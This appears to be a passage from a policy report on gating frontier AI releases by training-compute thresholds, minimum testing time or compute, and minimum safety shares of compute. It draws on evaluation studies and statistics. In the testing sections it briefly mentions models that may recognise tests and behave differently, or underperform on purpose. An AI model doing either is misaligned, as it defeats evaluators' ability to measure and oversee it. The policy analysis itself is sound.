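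This choice can greatly change the compute count. For each move, AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations to search for good positions and about 10<sup>11</sup> to learn from the result. Counting only the learning would leave out more than 99% of these operations. Erben and colleagues would include the search here because the positions were tailored to that one model.

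Inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a request, can also substitute for training compute. A user can let the model reason for longer, or have it write a hundred answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. They estimate that larger substitutions are possible in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times the inference compute can replace a thousand- to ten-thousandfold increase in training compute.

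Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that this may not be economical for developers, because every request then costs more. The expense is less of an obstacle for an attacker, who may need only one good answer. Since users can make this choice after release, the developer can't know the total when it applies for permission.

Tools and other software add abilities too. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other programs. Hooker notes that newer models accept long inputs, so someone could paste in sensitive biological data that the model never saw in training. None of this changes the training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to control AI through its chips, still lists distillation and inference among the main gaps in compute thresholds.

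### Hooker's critique and the reply to it

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have written them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her objections is that no government has explained why it chose 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup>. She thinks nobody could, because researchers are so bad at predicting what larger models will be able to do. Regulators will have to deal with too many harmless models if the number is too low, and the threshold becomes "decorative" if it is too high.

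She also argues that fixed limits suit only certain quantities. Doctors can use a fixed birth weight to decide which babies need extra care because birth weights have a stable, roughly bell-shaped distribution. But the distribution of training compute shifts every year and is heavily skewed, with a few models using far more than the rest.

Compute also doesn't reflect what a developer did to make a model safer. Two models with the same training compute get the same treatment even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests. Compute doesn't reflect where people use a model either. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Cohere's policy paper based on the essay, compares ignoring the setting to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, regardless of whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

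Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks. She lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. But training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. A small model trained on twenty times as much text as a model twenty times its size uses the same compute, so comparing models by size exaggerates how much less compute the smaller one needed. Transformer concedes that smaller models sometimes win, but replies that frontier language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute.

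Her example from biology is harder to rebut. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the separate biological threshold in President Biden's order by a factor of six without any obvious increase in risk, which suggests that the threshold was too low. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this but argue that a filter doesn't have to be exact. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided" because regulators can use both. Epoch AI likewise suggests that the purpose of compute thresholds could be to find the models that deserve scrutiny, without predicting precisely what they can do.

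This is a good defence of using compute as a filter, as the EU's threshold does, but not as a gate. The defence may weaken for filters too, since Epoch AI warns that the current compute count could become a worse guide even to which models are at the frontier.

### Legal loopholes and how to close them

Most developers already want to save compute because it is expensive. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives them another reason to look for these techniques, because staying under it avoids regulation. It can be hard to tell evasion from good engineering, because the methods are the same.

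Pistillo and Villalobos describe four kinds of loophole and propose a remedy for each. They wrote about Biden's now-revoked executive order and the EU AI Act, but the same questions arise for any rule based on training compute.

| Technique | Why the count can miss it | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer improves a finished model, and the rule may ignore the later training | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
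| Model reuse, including distillation | A new model learns from an older one, using up to about ten times less compute | Cover any model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or make the threshold ten times lower |
| Model expansion | The developer adds parameters to a trained model, saving 20% to 76% of the compute | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth of its usual value |
| Extra inference | The system does more work per answer and needs less training | Convert the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it |

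The 15% figure comes from the scaling law above. A 2% fall in prediction error is about the smallest that Pistillo and Villalobos consider statistically significant, and it takes 14.4% more compute. They want to exempt ordinary fine-tuning, which is sensible because Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models by the end of 2024.

But reasoning training does not fit this rule. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI used less than 10% extra compute to turn GPT-4o into o1. If so, the extra training would have fallen below the 15% threshold and not been counted. A small change in average prediction error doesn't reliably show how much a model has improved at hard problems.

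Adjusting a model's training count for extra inference compute can produce a figure far from any in the developer's records. For example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations would normally use about 10<sup>11</sup> for inference. If the developer raised that a thousandfold, Pistillo and Villalobos would treat the model as if its training had taken 10<sup>26</sup>. They add that the exchange rate between inference and training compute could differ between tasks.

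All four remedies make a filter harder to avoid but somewhat less accurate. In a gate, they would replace a fairly exact number with rough multipliers, several of them from experiments on much smaller models. A developer whose product exceeded the limit because of an assumed tenfold saving would have a strong reason to challenge that assumption in court.

### What outsiders know about the 2026 models

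A developer could also report a false number, and outsiders would have little to check it against. The leading closed models of 2026 lack public estimates of their training compute. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, among the companies building reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its methods and compute.

Knowing a developer's hardware helps outsiders estimate, very roughly, how much compute it could use. By July 2024, xAI had a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis. Each chip can theoretically do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, though training usually achieves 20% to 60% of that speed. A large run lasts two to four months, so a run on the whole cluster could use about 10<sup>26</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Hardware available in 2024 could therefore pass the American threshold, but the size of a cluster isn't enough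 to work out how much compute went into a particular model.

If the developer cooperates, a regulator can do better by comparing the hardware count with the count from the model's design. In the 23 models for which Erben and colleagues had both counts, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference hardly matters for a filter, but with a gate at 10<sup>26</sup>, a model could fall below the gate by one method, at 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and above it by the other, at 1.26 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

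Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This could expose false reports, but it would also draw attention to every developer with a better algorithm. Undeclared training runs are harder to find. Cloud providers' records could reveal some of them, but it is unclear whether the EU Act lets regulators demand those records.

### Keeping the number up to date

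A compute limit meant to stop a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to select the most advanced models for examination has to rise as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations and 81 will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> by the end of 2028. Such projections are very uncertain. Those of Erben and colleagues, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10<sup>25</sup>.

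Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, with a review twice a year, because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The largest training runs can double in size in six months. The limit for a release gate would instead have to fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> in 2024 becomes 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, would have passed in 2024 but would fail in 2026, although the model is the same. To avoid this, the rule would need a different limit for each year of training.

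Regulators could avoid constant amendments by indexing the threshold to the frontier. Hooker would examine roughly the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on several measures. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so moves with incomes. Erben and colleagues discuss setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. They warn that developers could not plan around a moving threshold and might time their announcements to shift it, and that it would not account for improvements in efficiency.

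Indexing a gate in this way would also reward companies for training larger models. If the ceiling is a tenth of the largest known run, a company that wants to release a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs somebody to train one with 10<sup>27</sup>. It could train that larger model itself and never release it.

A law can at least specify who may change the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, recommends that policymakers be able to revise a threshold's value or replace its metric. An early draft of California's SB 1047 tried to build revision into its definition of a covered model, which included any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. The final bill dropped this wording.

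The draft resembles what researchers call effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler consider it highly promising. But the adjustment is only as accurate as the estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2026 would count as 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2024 terms. With the range of 1 to 50 times a year, it could count as anything from 10<sup>25</sup> to 2.5 × 10<sup>28</sup>.

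## Could a minimum of testing time or testing compute be the gate?

A regulator that can't say how much training makes a model dangerous could still require a minimum amount of testing before release, such as 20 working days or testing compute equal to 1% of the training compute. Such a rule is easy to write and fairly easy to check. But it could be the sole gate for release only if a fixed amount of testing reliably showed whether a model was safe.

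### Days, computation or delay

The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act already treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations by outside testers, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

They also say that testers who get one to three weeks can mostly run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but rarely have time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, also tends to be shallow. More time can also show that a model that looked dangerous at first is not, so developers can benefit too.

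The minimum could instead be a fixed share of the training compute. Independent inspectors would spend that share on testing the model at several points during training and could pause the run if they found something alarming. Unlike a waiting period before release, this testing starts early enough to catch some dangers while the model is still inside the company.

A small share buys a lot of testing. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, for N parameters and D tokens of training text, and running the finished model takes about 2 × N operations per token. If the inspectors get a share s of the training compute, they can therefore run the model for:

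(s × 6 × N × D) / (2 × N) = 3 × s × D tokens

The number of parameters cancels out. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, a 1% share would pay for about 470 billion tokens of testing. (This ignores the extra cost of very long inputs.)

A testing minimum that scales with training compute has some of the same weaknesses as a limit on training compute. A distilled model trained with a tenth of its teacher's compute would need only a tenth of the testing, even if it could do nearly everything the teacher can.

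The rule could also just require developers to wait before releasing a model. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, considers what would happen if American companies kept building models but held each one back longer for testing. Its example is an extra six months, which it does not propose as a legal minimum.

The usual objection to a minimum testing time is that Chinese companies would use the delay to take the lead. ChinaTalk thinks this is less likely than many people assume. It cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that Chinese companies gain about six and a half months from distilling American models. If American models came out six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap between the best models on each side might barely change. However, the estimate is based on little evidence, and delaying a model's release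 wouldn't stop spies from stealing it.

ChinaTalk also points out that delaying release does not slow the growth of AI's abilities. Developers would have more powerful models in-house for longer, and the Hugging Face breach began with an unreleased model in an internal test. Unless the tests are secure, more testing before release can therefore increase the risk from unreleased models while reducing the risk from released ones.

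### How long testers get now

Outside testers have often had much less than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell from public information, no leading company had given outside testers more than 20 business days.

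Staff inside the companies are short of time too. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues write in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) that teams often test models under "intense time pressure", which makes errors and misjudgements more likely. They cite, among other reports, a 2025 *Financial Times* story that OpenAI had cut its safety testing to days.

The number of government tests has since grown. By May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it models before release, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware. The number of assessments doesn't show how long the center had with each model.

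The 30 days in President Trump's June 2026 order are a voluntary maximum, so a developer could offer three days or none. That makes them unusable as a minimum. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the testing framework that followed in August is about hacking. Even a full 30 days would therefore leave biological risks to other tests.

If a law set a minimum, regulators would need to know how much time each team had. McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard, STREAM, that covers part of this. It sets out what developers should publish about their tests of chemical and biological abilities, and 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society advised on it. One item is how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment. This can differ a lot from how long the tests ran, since a team might test for a month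 and get the final scores the night before launch.

For full marks, a developer must also:

- name the exact version of the model that it tested;
- state the limits on resources, such as the maximum number of tokens per answer;
- give the number of times it ran each test;
- describe how hard testers tried to get around the safeguards, for example in hours spent.

A sample passage in STREAM, about an invented model, describes a red team that worked for six weeks and 240 person-hours in total, the equivalent of one person working full time. A six-week minimum would treat this the same as six weeks of work by a team of fifty, so a minimum testing time would need to count person-hours as well as calendar days.

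STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer could score well on the time item by honestly reporting that its staff had one afternoon for testing.

### Scores that rise with the budget

Even skilled testers with plenty of time can underestimate a model if they give it too little inference compute, and many standard tests cut the model off early.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In their main experiment, they tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added earlier results from two hacking benchmarks, one covering ten models and the other five.

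Each model made five attempts at every task under each set of conditions. An attempt had a limit of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, counting everything the model read and wrote. When the model's working notes grew too long, it summarised the older parts and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and on most benchmarks one correct answer counted as success. In half of the main experiment the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

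The table compares the usual budget per attempt with the larger one. The gain is the average rise in score between the two, which McFadyen and colleagues calculated for the five main benchmarks. Where the usual budget is a range, they calculated the gain from its upper end.

| Benchmark | Task | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the limit |
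|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six, depending on feedback |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| TerminalBench | Work in a command line | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Real software engineering | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
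| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Cyber CTFs | 71 short hacking challenges | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones | One long simulated attack in 32 steps | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

The two large gains are averages over very different models, and the spread between models was almost as big as the gains. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training.

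The hacking results matter most for a decision about release. All ten models were still solving more of the short challenges when they reached 50 million tokens, so nobody knows how many more they could have solved. On the long simulated attack, two of the five models levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability at a low score, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the newest, apparently levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

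Larger budgets made little difference on the medical and software benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues warn against concluding that the models had reached their limit there, because the tests used one simple setup and the same models might do better with an improved one. They regard their results as a lower bound.

Results also depend on how testers divide the budget and whether they give the model feedback. Splitting the same total into ten shorter attempts instead of one long one raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it raised the average by only about 3 points, and three of the newest models did worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit more than one answer added 25 points when it was told whether each was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, so tests with feedback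 are more realistic for hacking than for tasks where nobody can quickly check the answer.

A test result therefore can't be interpreted without its token budget. Suppose a rule holds back any model that scores above 40% on some benchmark, and a new model scores 35% with 64,000 tokens per attempt. If it gained as much from a larger budget as the average model did on Humanity's Last Exam, it would score about 47% with 5 million tokens. Whether the developer could release the model would depend on the token budget, which the rule doesn't specify.

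This is a good argument for a minimum amount of testing compute, but also a reason to doubt that any fixed minimum would stay adequate, because newer models usually make better use of large compute budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. A budget large enough to reveal nearly everything a 2025 model could do might miss much more of what its successor can do.

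A regulator could tell testers to keep raising the token budget until the score levels off, instead of setting a fixed minimum. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point to the score. On the short hacking challenges, none of the ten models had reached that point at 50 million tokens, so nobody yet knows how large a budget such a rule would require.

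Compute is probably not the main obstacle. Five attempts at each of the 71 challenges, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would use at most about 18 billion tokens. For a model trained on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B, 1% of the training compute would be enough to run all of these attempts 26 times.

### How many clean trials are enough

Testing compute also limits how many times testers can try to make a model misbehave. Suppose they try n times and never succeed. If the model really fails at a rate p, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

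(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, testers need 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so testers need about 47,000 trials for the same assurance. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a popular product, because a million uses a day would produce 100 failures a day. To show that the model fails less than once a day at that level of use, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

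Suppose five experts each work eight hours a day and need ten minutes to judge an answer. Together they can judge 240 answers a day.

| Time available | Answers judged | Failure rate ruled out if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 business days | 1,200 | 1 in 400 |
| 20 business days | 4,800 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 125 business days | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Extending testing from one week to the EU's 20 business days lowers the bound by a factor of four. These experts would still need about half a year to lower it to 1 in 10,000.

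Software can judge answers much faster, if the testers trust it, but they then have to choose between many short trials and fewer long ones. 470 billion tokens would cover 47 million trials of 10,000 tokens each, or about 9,400 trials of 50 million tokens each. The long trials are the ones that might reveal a serious hacking ability, but 9,400 clean ones rule out only rates of about 1 in 3,100 or higher.

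The same reasoning applies when testers want to show that a model can't do something. If it fails at a task five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, which is better than 3/n with so few trials.) An attacker who can try fifty times has a much better chance of succeeding than the five failures suggest.

All of these figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers learn much less from a thousand rewordings of one question than from a thousand different questions. People who want to misuse a model also search for a request that works and may then share it, so a failure that is very rare among ordinary requests can happen almost every time for someone who knows how to cause it.

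The acceptable failure rate depends on the type of failure. A company could tolerate 100 rude answers a day, but not 100 sets of usable instructions for making a pathogen. So the minimum number of trials would have to differ by type of harm, and someone would have to decide how much of each harm to accept.

### How testers can meet the floor and still miss the danger

Hours of testing are only useful if the tests are hard enough. A developer whose release depends on total hours has a reason to fill them with tests that are cheap and unlikely to reveal problems. It could, for example, run HealthBench with 10 million tokens per attempt, 625 times the usual limit of 16,000, which revealed almost nothing new in the study. A regulator could require tests from an approved list, but then the usefulness of the minimum would depend more on the quality of the list than on the number of hours.

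The tested model may also differ from the released one. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly during a 20-day evaluation, while the developer is still preparing it for release. Sometimes the difference is deliberate. AI companies give the US testing center versions with reduced guardrails, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. This is sensible for measuring what a model can do, because refusals would otherwise hide some of its abilities. But testing whether the released version's guardrails work takes separate hours on a version that has them.

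A model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown low rates of deception. If the model behaved well partly because it had recognised the test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. More hours of the same tests would not help, and 30,000 clean trials would only put an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves when it recognises a test. A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of ability.

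Limited access also weakens testing. A company could give testers the full 20 days but only let them send questions and read the answers. Charnock and colleagues think deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, for example because testers who see the probabilities behind each answer need fewer samples. But they don't consider time and access interchangeable. Some hidden flaws are very hard to find from questions and answers alone, however long the testers have.

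### What a floor could still prevent

Supporters of a minimum can accept all of this and still want one, because the alternative may be no firm commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against practices from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development.

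Outsiders can check whether a company gave testers the model on 1 March and released it on 29 March, but not whether it kept a promise to test "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. A legal minimum would limit how far they could fall.

A minimum would help most where testers now get only a few days. With more time, they could rerun failed tests, try larger compute budgets and look into odd results before the company commits to a launch date. This doesn't guarantee that they would find a dangerous ability, but they could much more easily miss one in only a week.

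Delaying a release could cost developers a lot of money. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball's argument that companies earn back a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay cuts into that period, though the loss is smaller than Ball's argument suggests if every rival also has to wait. But a six-month delay would be much harder to bear than a four-week one, particularly if foreign competitors did not have to wait.

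Lawmakers who set a minimum testing time would also have to decide when the clock restarts. Suppose the minimum is 20 days, and on day 18 testers find a flaw that the developer fixes by training the model further. Nobody has tested the new version. If the 20 days start again, the developer has a reason to leave small flaws unfixed, or to hope that testers miss them. Without a restart, the developer can release a model that differs a great deal from the one they tested.

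A shorter second round for minor changes would be a reasonable compromise. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that basic access may be enough for minor updates, while models with a big jump in ability need more. But a small amount of extra training can sometimes improve a model a lot, as OpenAI's o1 probably showed, so someone with technical knowledge would have to judge which changes are minor.

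## Could a minimum share of staff, money or compute for safety be the gate?

Testing can reveal that a model is dangerous, but someone also has to know how to make it safer. Safety research includes getting models to do what people intend, understanding what happens inside them, and preventing misuse. It competes with product development for staff, money and chips. One proposal is to reserve a minimum share of a company's resources for safety research, and a gate could block releases from any company that falls short.

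### A third of the budget

The best-known figure is one-third. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and about 22 co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least that share of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton are pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and their co-authors include computer scientists, lawyers and economists. The call first appeared in 2023, the week before the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, as VentureBeat reported, and *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

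Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They also argued that many safety problems need dedicated research because developers can't solve them just by training bigger models. They described a one-third share for safety as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable, but gave no calculation showing that it would be enough.

Their broad list of research areas includes honesty, dangerous-capability tests and ways to understand a model's inner workings, but also reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled attacks. A company could therefore reach a third without any work on controlling a very capable system.

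They wanted safety cases, not the share, to be the test for releasing models, with the developer bearing the burden of proof.

### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

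The company disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received close to 20%. Managers set the team's budget every quarter along with everyone else's and routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The team received 1% to 2% of the company's compute, according to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's short summary of a New Yorker investigation.

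It is unclear exactly what OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more chips. The table shows the share of total capacity that would go to safety under each reading if capacity doubled every year (an invented rate).

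| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 capacity every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 capacity every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% of the 2023 capacity for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

On the third reading, a team with 1% of the compute in its first year would have been on schedule. OpenAI's announcement also said it expected many teams to contribute, so the company could argue that work elsewhere counted toward the 20%. Kahn's sources thought OpenAI had broken its promise, and the refused requests support that view. But a regulator who tried to enforce the same sentence in court might well lose. A law would have to define the total, the period and which teams count.

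### The AI Futures Project's compute shares

A more detailed proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, appeared in August 2026. It followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The proposal offers several ways to do this within the United States. AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy scenarios about advanced AI, calls its ideas tentative and says it developed them in less than a week.

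One option is to divide a company's compute into three parts. At least 70% would go to running models for outside customers, and at least 25% to safety research that the company publishes. The company could also donate the safety compute to non-profits. At most 5% would be left for making models more capable.

The 70% minimum lets companies keep earning money while they develop new models more slowly. A company might try to get around it by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models, which would look like ordinary customer use. AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Outside auditors with extensive access to each company would check how it used its compute.

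The safety minimum would begin lower and rise in steps:

1. Companies set aside about 5% of their compute for safety. This is low enough that little would go wrong if they spent all of it on making models more capable.
2. They publish the results of everything they run on that compute. They also publish the code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design.
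3. Researchers who want to keep more secret can appeal to the auditors, who see the full records and make sure that the company publishes any advance in capability.
4. The government adjusts the rules until the compute produces safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raises the minimum to about 25%.

Publication is meant to avoid the need to decide which experiments count as safety research. AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find that decision very hard, because companies know much more about their own work and most research probably serves both safety and capabilities.

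The idea is to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a company spends $10 million of compute on finding a better training method. If it keeps the method secret, it gains a $30 million advantage over its rivals. If it has to publish, it still pays the $10 million, but its rivals get the method for free. The company would do better to use its unpublished 5% for that work and spend the published compute on safety.

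This seems right, but publication removes only part of the advantage. A company that uses its discovery for three months before publishing it still has a head start. Publication also doesn't make research useful. A company could meet the minimum by running an enormous, pointless safety experiment and publishing everything.

Requiring publication can also make the research less useful. A company may not want its safety researchers to work with its newest code and methods if they have to publish the code afterwards. The researchers might then study older or simpler systems, and their results might not apply to the models that matter most. AI Futures Project acknowledges this trade-off and is unsure how much secrecy to allow. It suggests that auditors could instead check whether work is really about safety and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights. That would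 allow more realistic experiments, but it would rely on the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

AI Futures Project also modelled the full 70% and 25% minimums, starting when AI can fully automate software engineering. It assumed that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute. Capability work would then effectively get 10% of compute, as if companies had to use 90% for customers.

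In the model, progress slows, but most of the extra time comes while AI systems are still relatively weak. AI Futures Project would prefer most of it to come later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research. The result also depends on the assumption that 5% of all compute, a fifth of the safety share, helps capabilities. If half of the safety compute helped capabilities, rather than a fifth, capability work would effectively get 17.5% of all compute.

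These minimums limit how fast a company can build new models, but they don't restrict which models it can release. If anything, a company that must use 70% of its compute for customers has another reason to release models that customers want. AI Futures Project itself considers compute shares a weaker proxy than a direct assessment of risk, and would eventually prefer a limit on each company's estimated risk per month.

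### What companies disclose now

Anthropic has given the clearest recent figure for safety's share of compute. In one sample week in July 2026, safety work used 6% of the company's AI research and development compute and 12% of the compute for AI-driven research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. That week may not be typical, and Anthropic chose what to count as safety.

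This 6% isn't directly comparable with the 25% that AI Futures Project proposes, because the 25% is a share of all compute, including what customers use. The table puts the figures on the same basis by assuming that research and development takes 30% of a company's compute. It also treats Bengio and colleagues' share of money as a share of compute.

| Figure | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
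|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sample week | 6% | 1.8% |
| AI Futures Project's starting minimum | 17% | 5% |
| Bengio and colleagues' one-third | 33% | 10% |
| AI Futures Project's full minimum | 83% | 25% |

On this assumption, even the starting minimum would be almost three times what Anthropic reported. A "25% rule" could require very different amounts depending on which total is used, and companies would have good reason to lobby for the total that makes the rule easier to meet.

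Spending figures are harder to find. Anthropic's draft IPO prospectus did not include how much it spends on safety research, The Indian Express reports. The public version, filed on 26 October 2026, shows $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. That figure presumably includes the cost of running Claude for customers, so taking 6% of it would not give the safety budget.

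In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The figure matches the 2023 pledge, but that pledge was for research into controlling much smarter AI systems, whereas monitoring means watching what AI systems do. If a legal minimum counted both, a company that added 20% of monitoring to all its work could already count 17% of its compute as safety (20 out of every 120 units) without doing any of that research.

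There is a good case for counting either monitoring, which can prevent harm now, or research, which may prevent worse harm later, toward a minimum share for safety. But a single percentage covering both would let a company replace the more expensive kind of work with the cheaper one.

No current, comparable count of safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind appears to be public. Kahn put OpenAI's Superalignment team at about 25 people when it closed, but that figure left out people working on safety elsewhere in the company.

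### Counting papers

Outsiders can at least count what companies publish. For *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. An AI model estimated from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then classified each item as safety or not and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

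OpenAI's share had risen, DeepMind's had risen slightly, and Anthropic's had clearly fallen. The fall surprised Finke because Anthropic has a reputation for putting safety first. He suggested that the company might be doing as much safety research as before but publishing more about its products.

Finke described the count as an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to the question he cared about. A short blog post counts as much as a year's research, and a blog is not an index of papers. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies also overlapped or nearly did.

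Readers of Finke's cross-posted version found further problems with the count. It missed a separate site where Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts. DeepMind's safety share is lower because it does a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its main language models. Companies also rarely publish research that makes their main language models more capable.

Selective publication can make safety's share of a company's papers much larger than its share of the research. A company with 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects might publish one paper on each safety project but on only 10 of the capability projects. Half of its papers would then be about safety, although safety is only a tenth of its research. A gate based on papers would reward the company for keeping even more of its capability work secret.

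### Capability work with a safety label

An auditor with full access to a company's records would still have to decide what counts as safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far common safety benchmarks measured anything separate from general ability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

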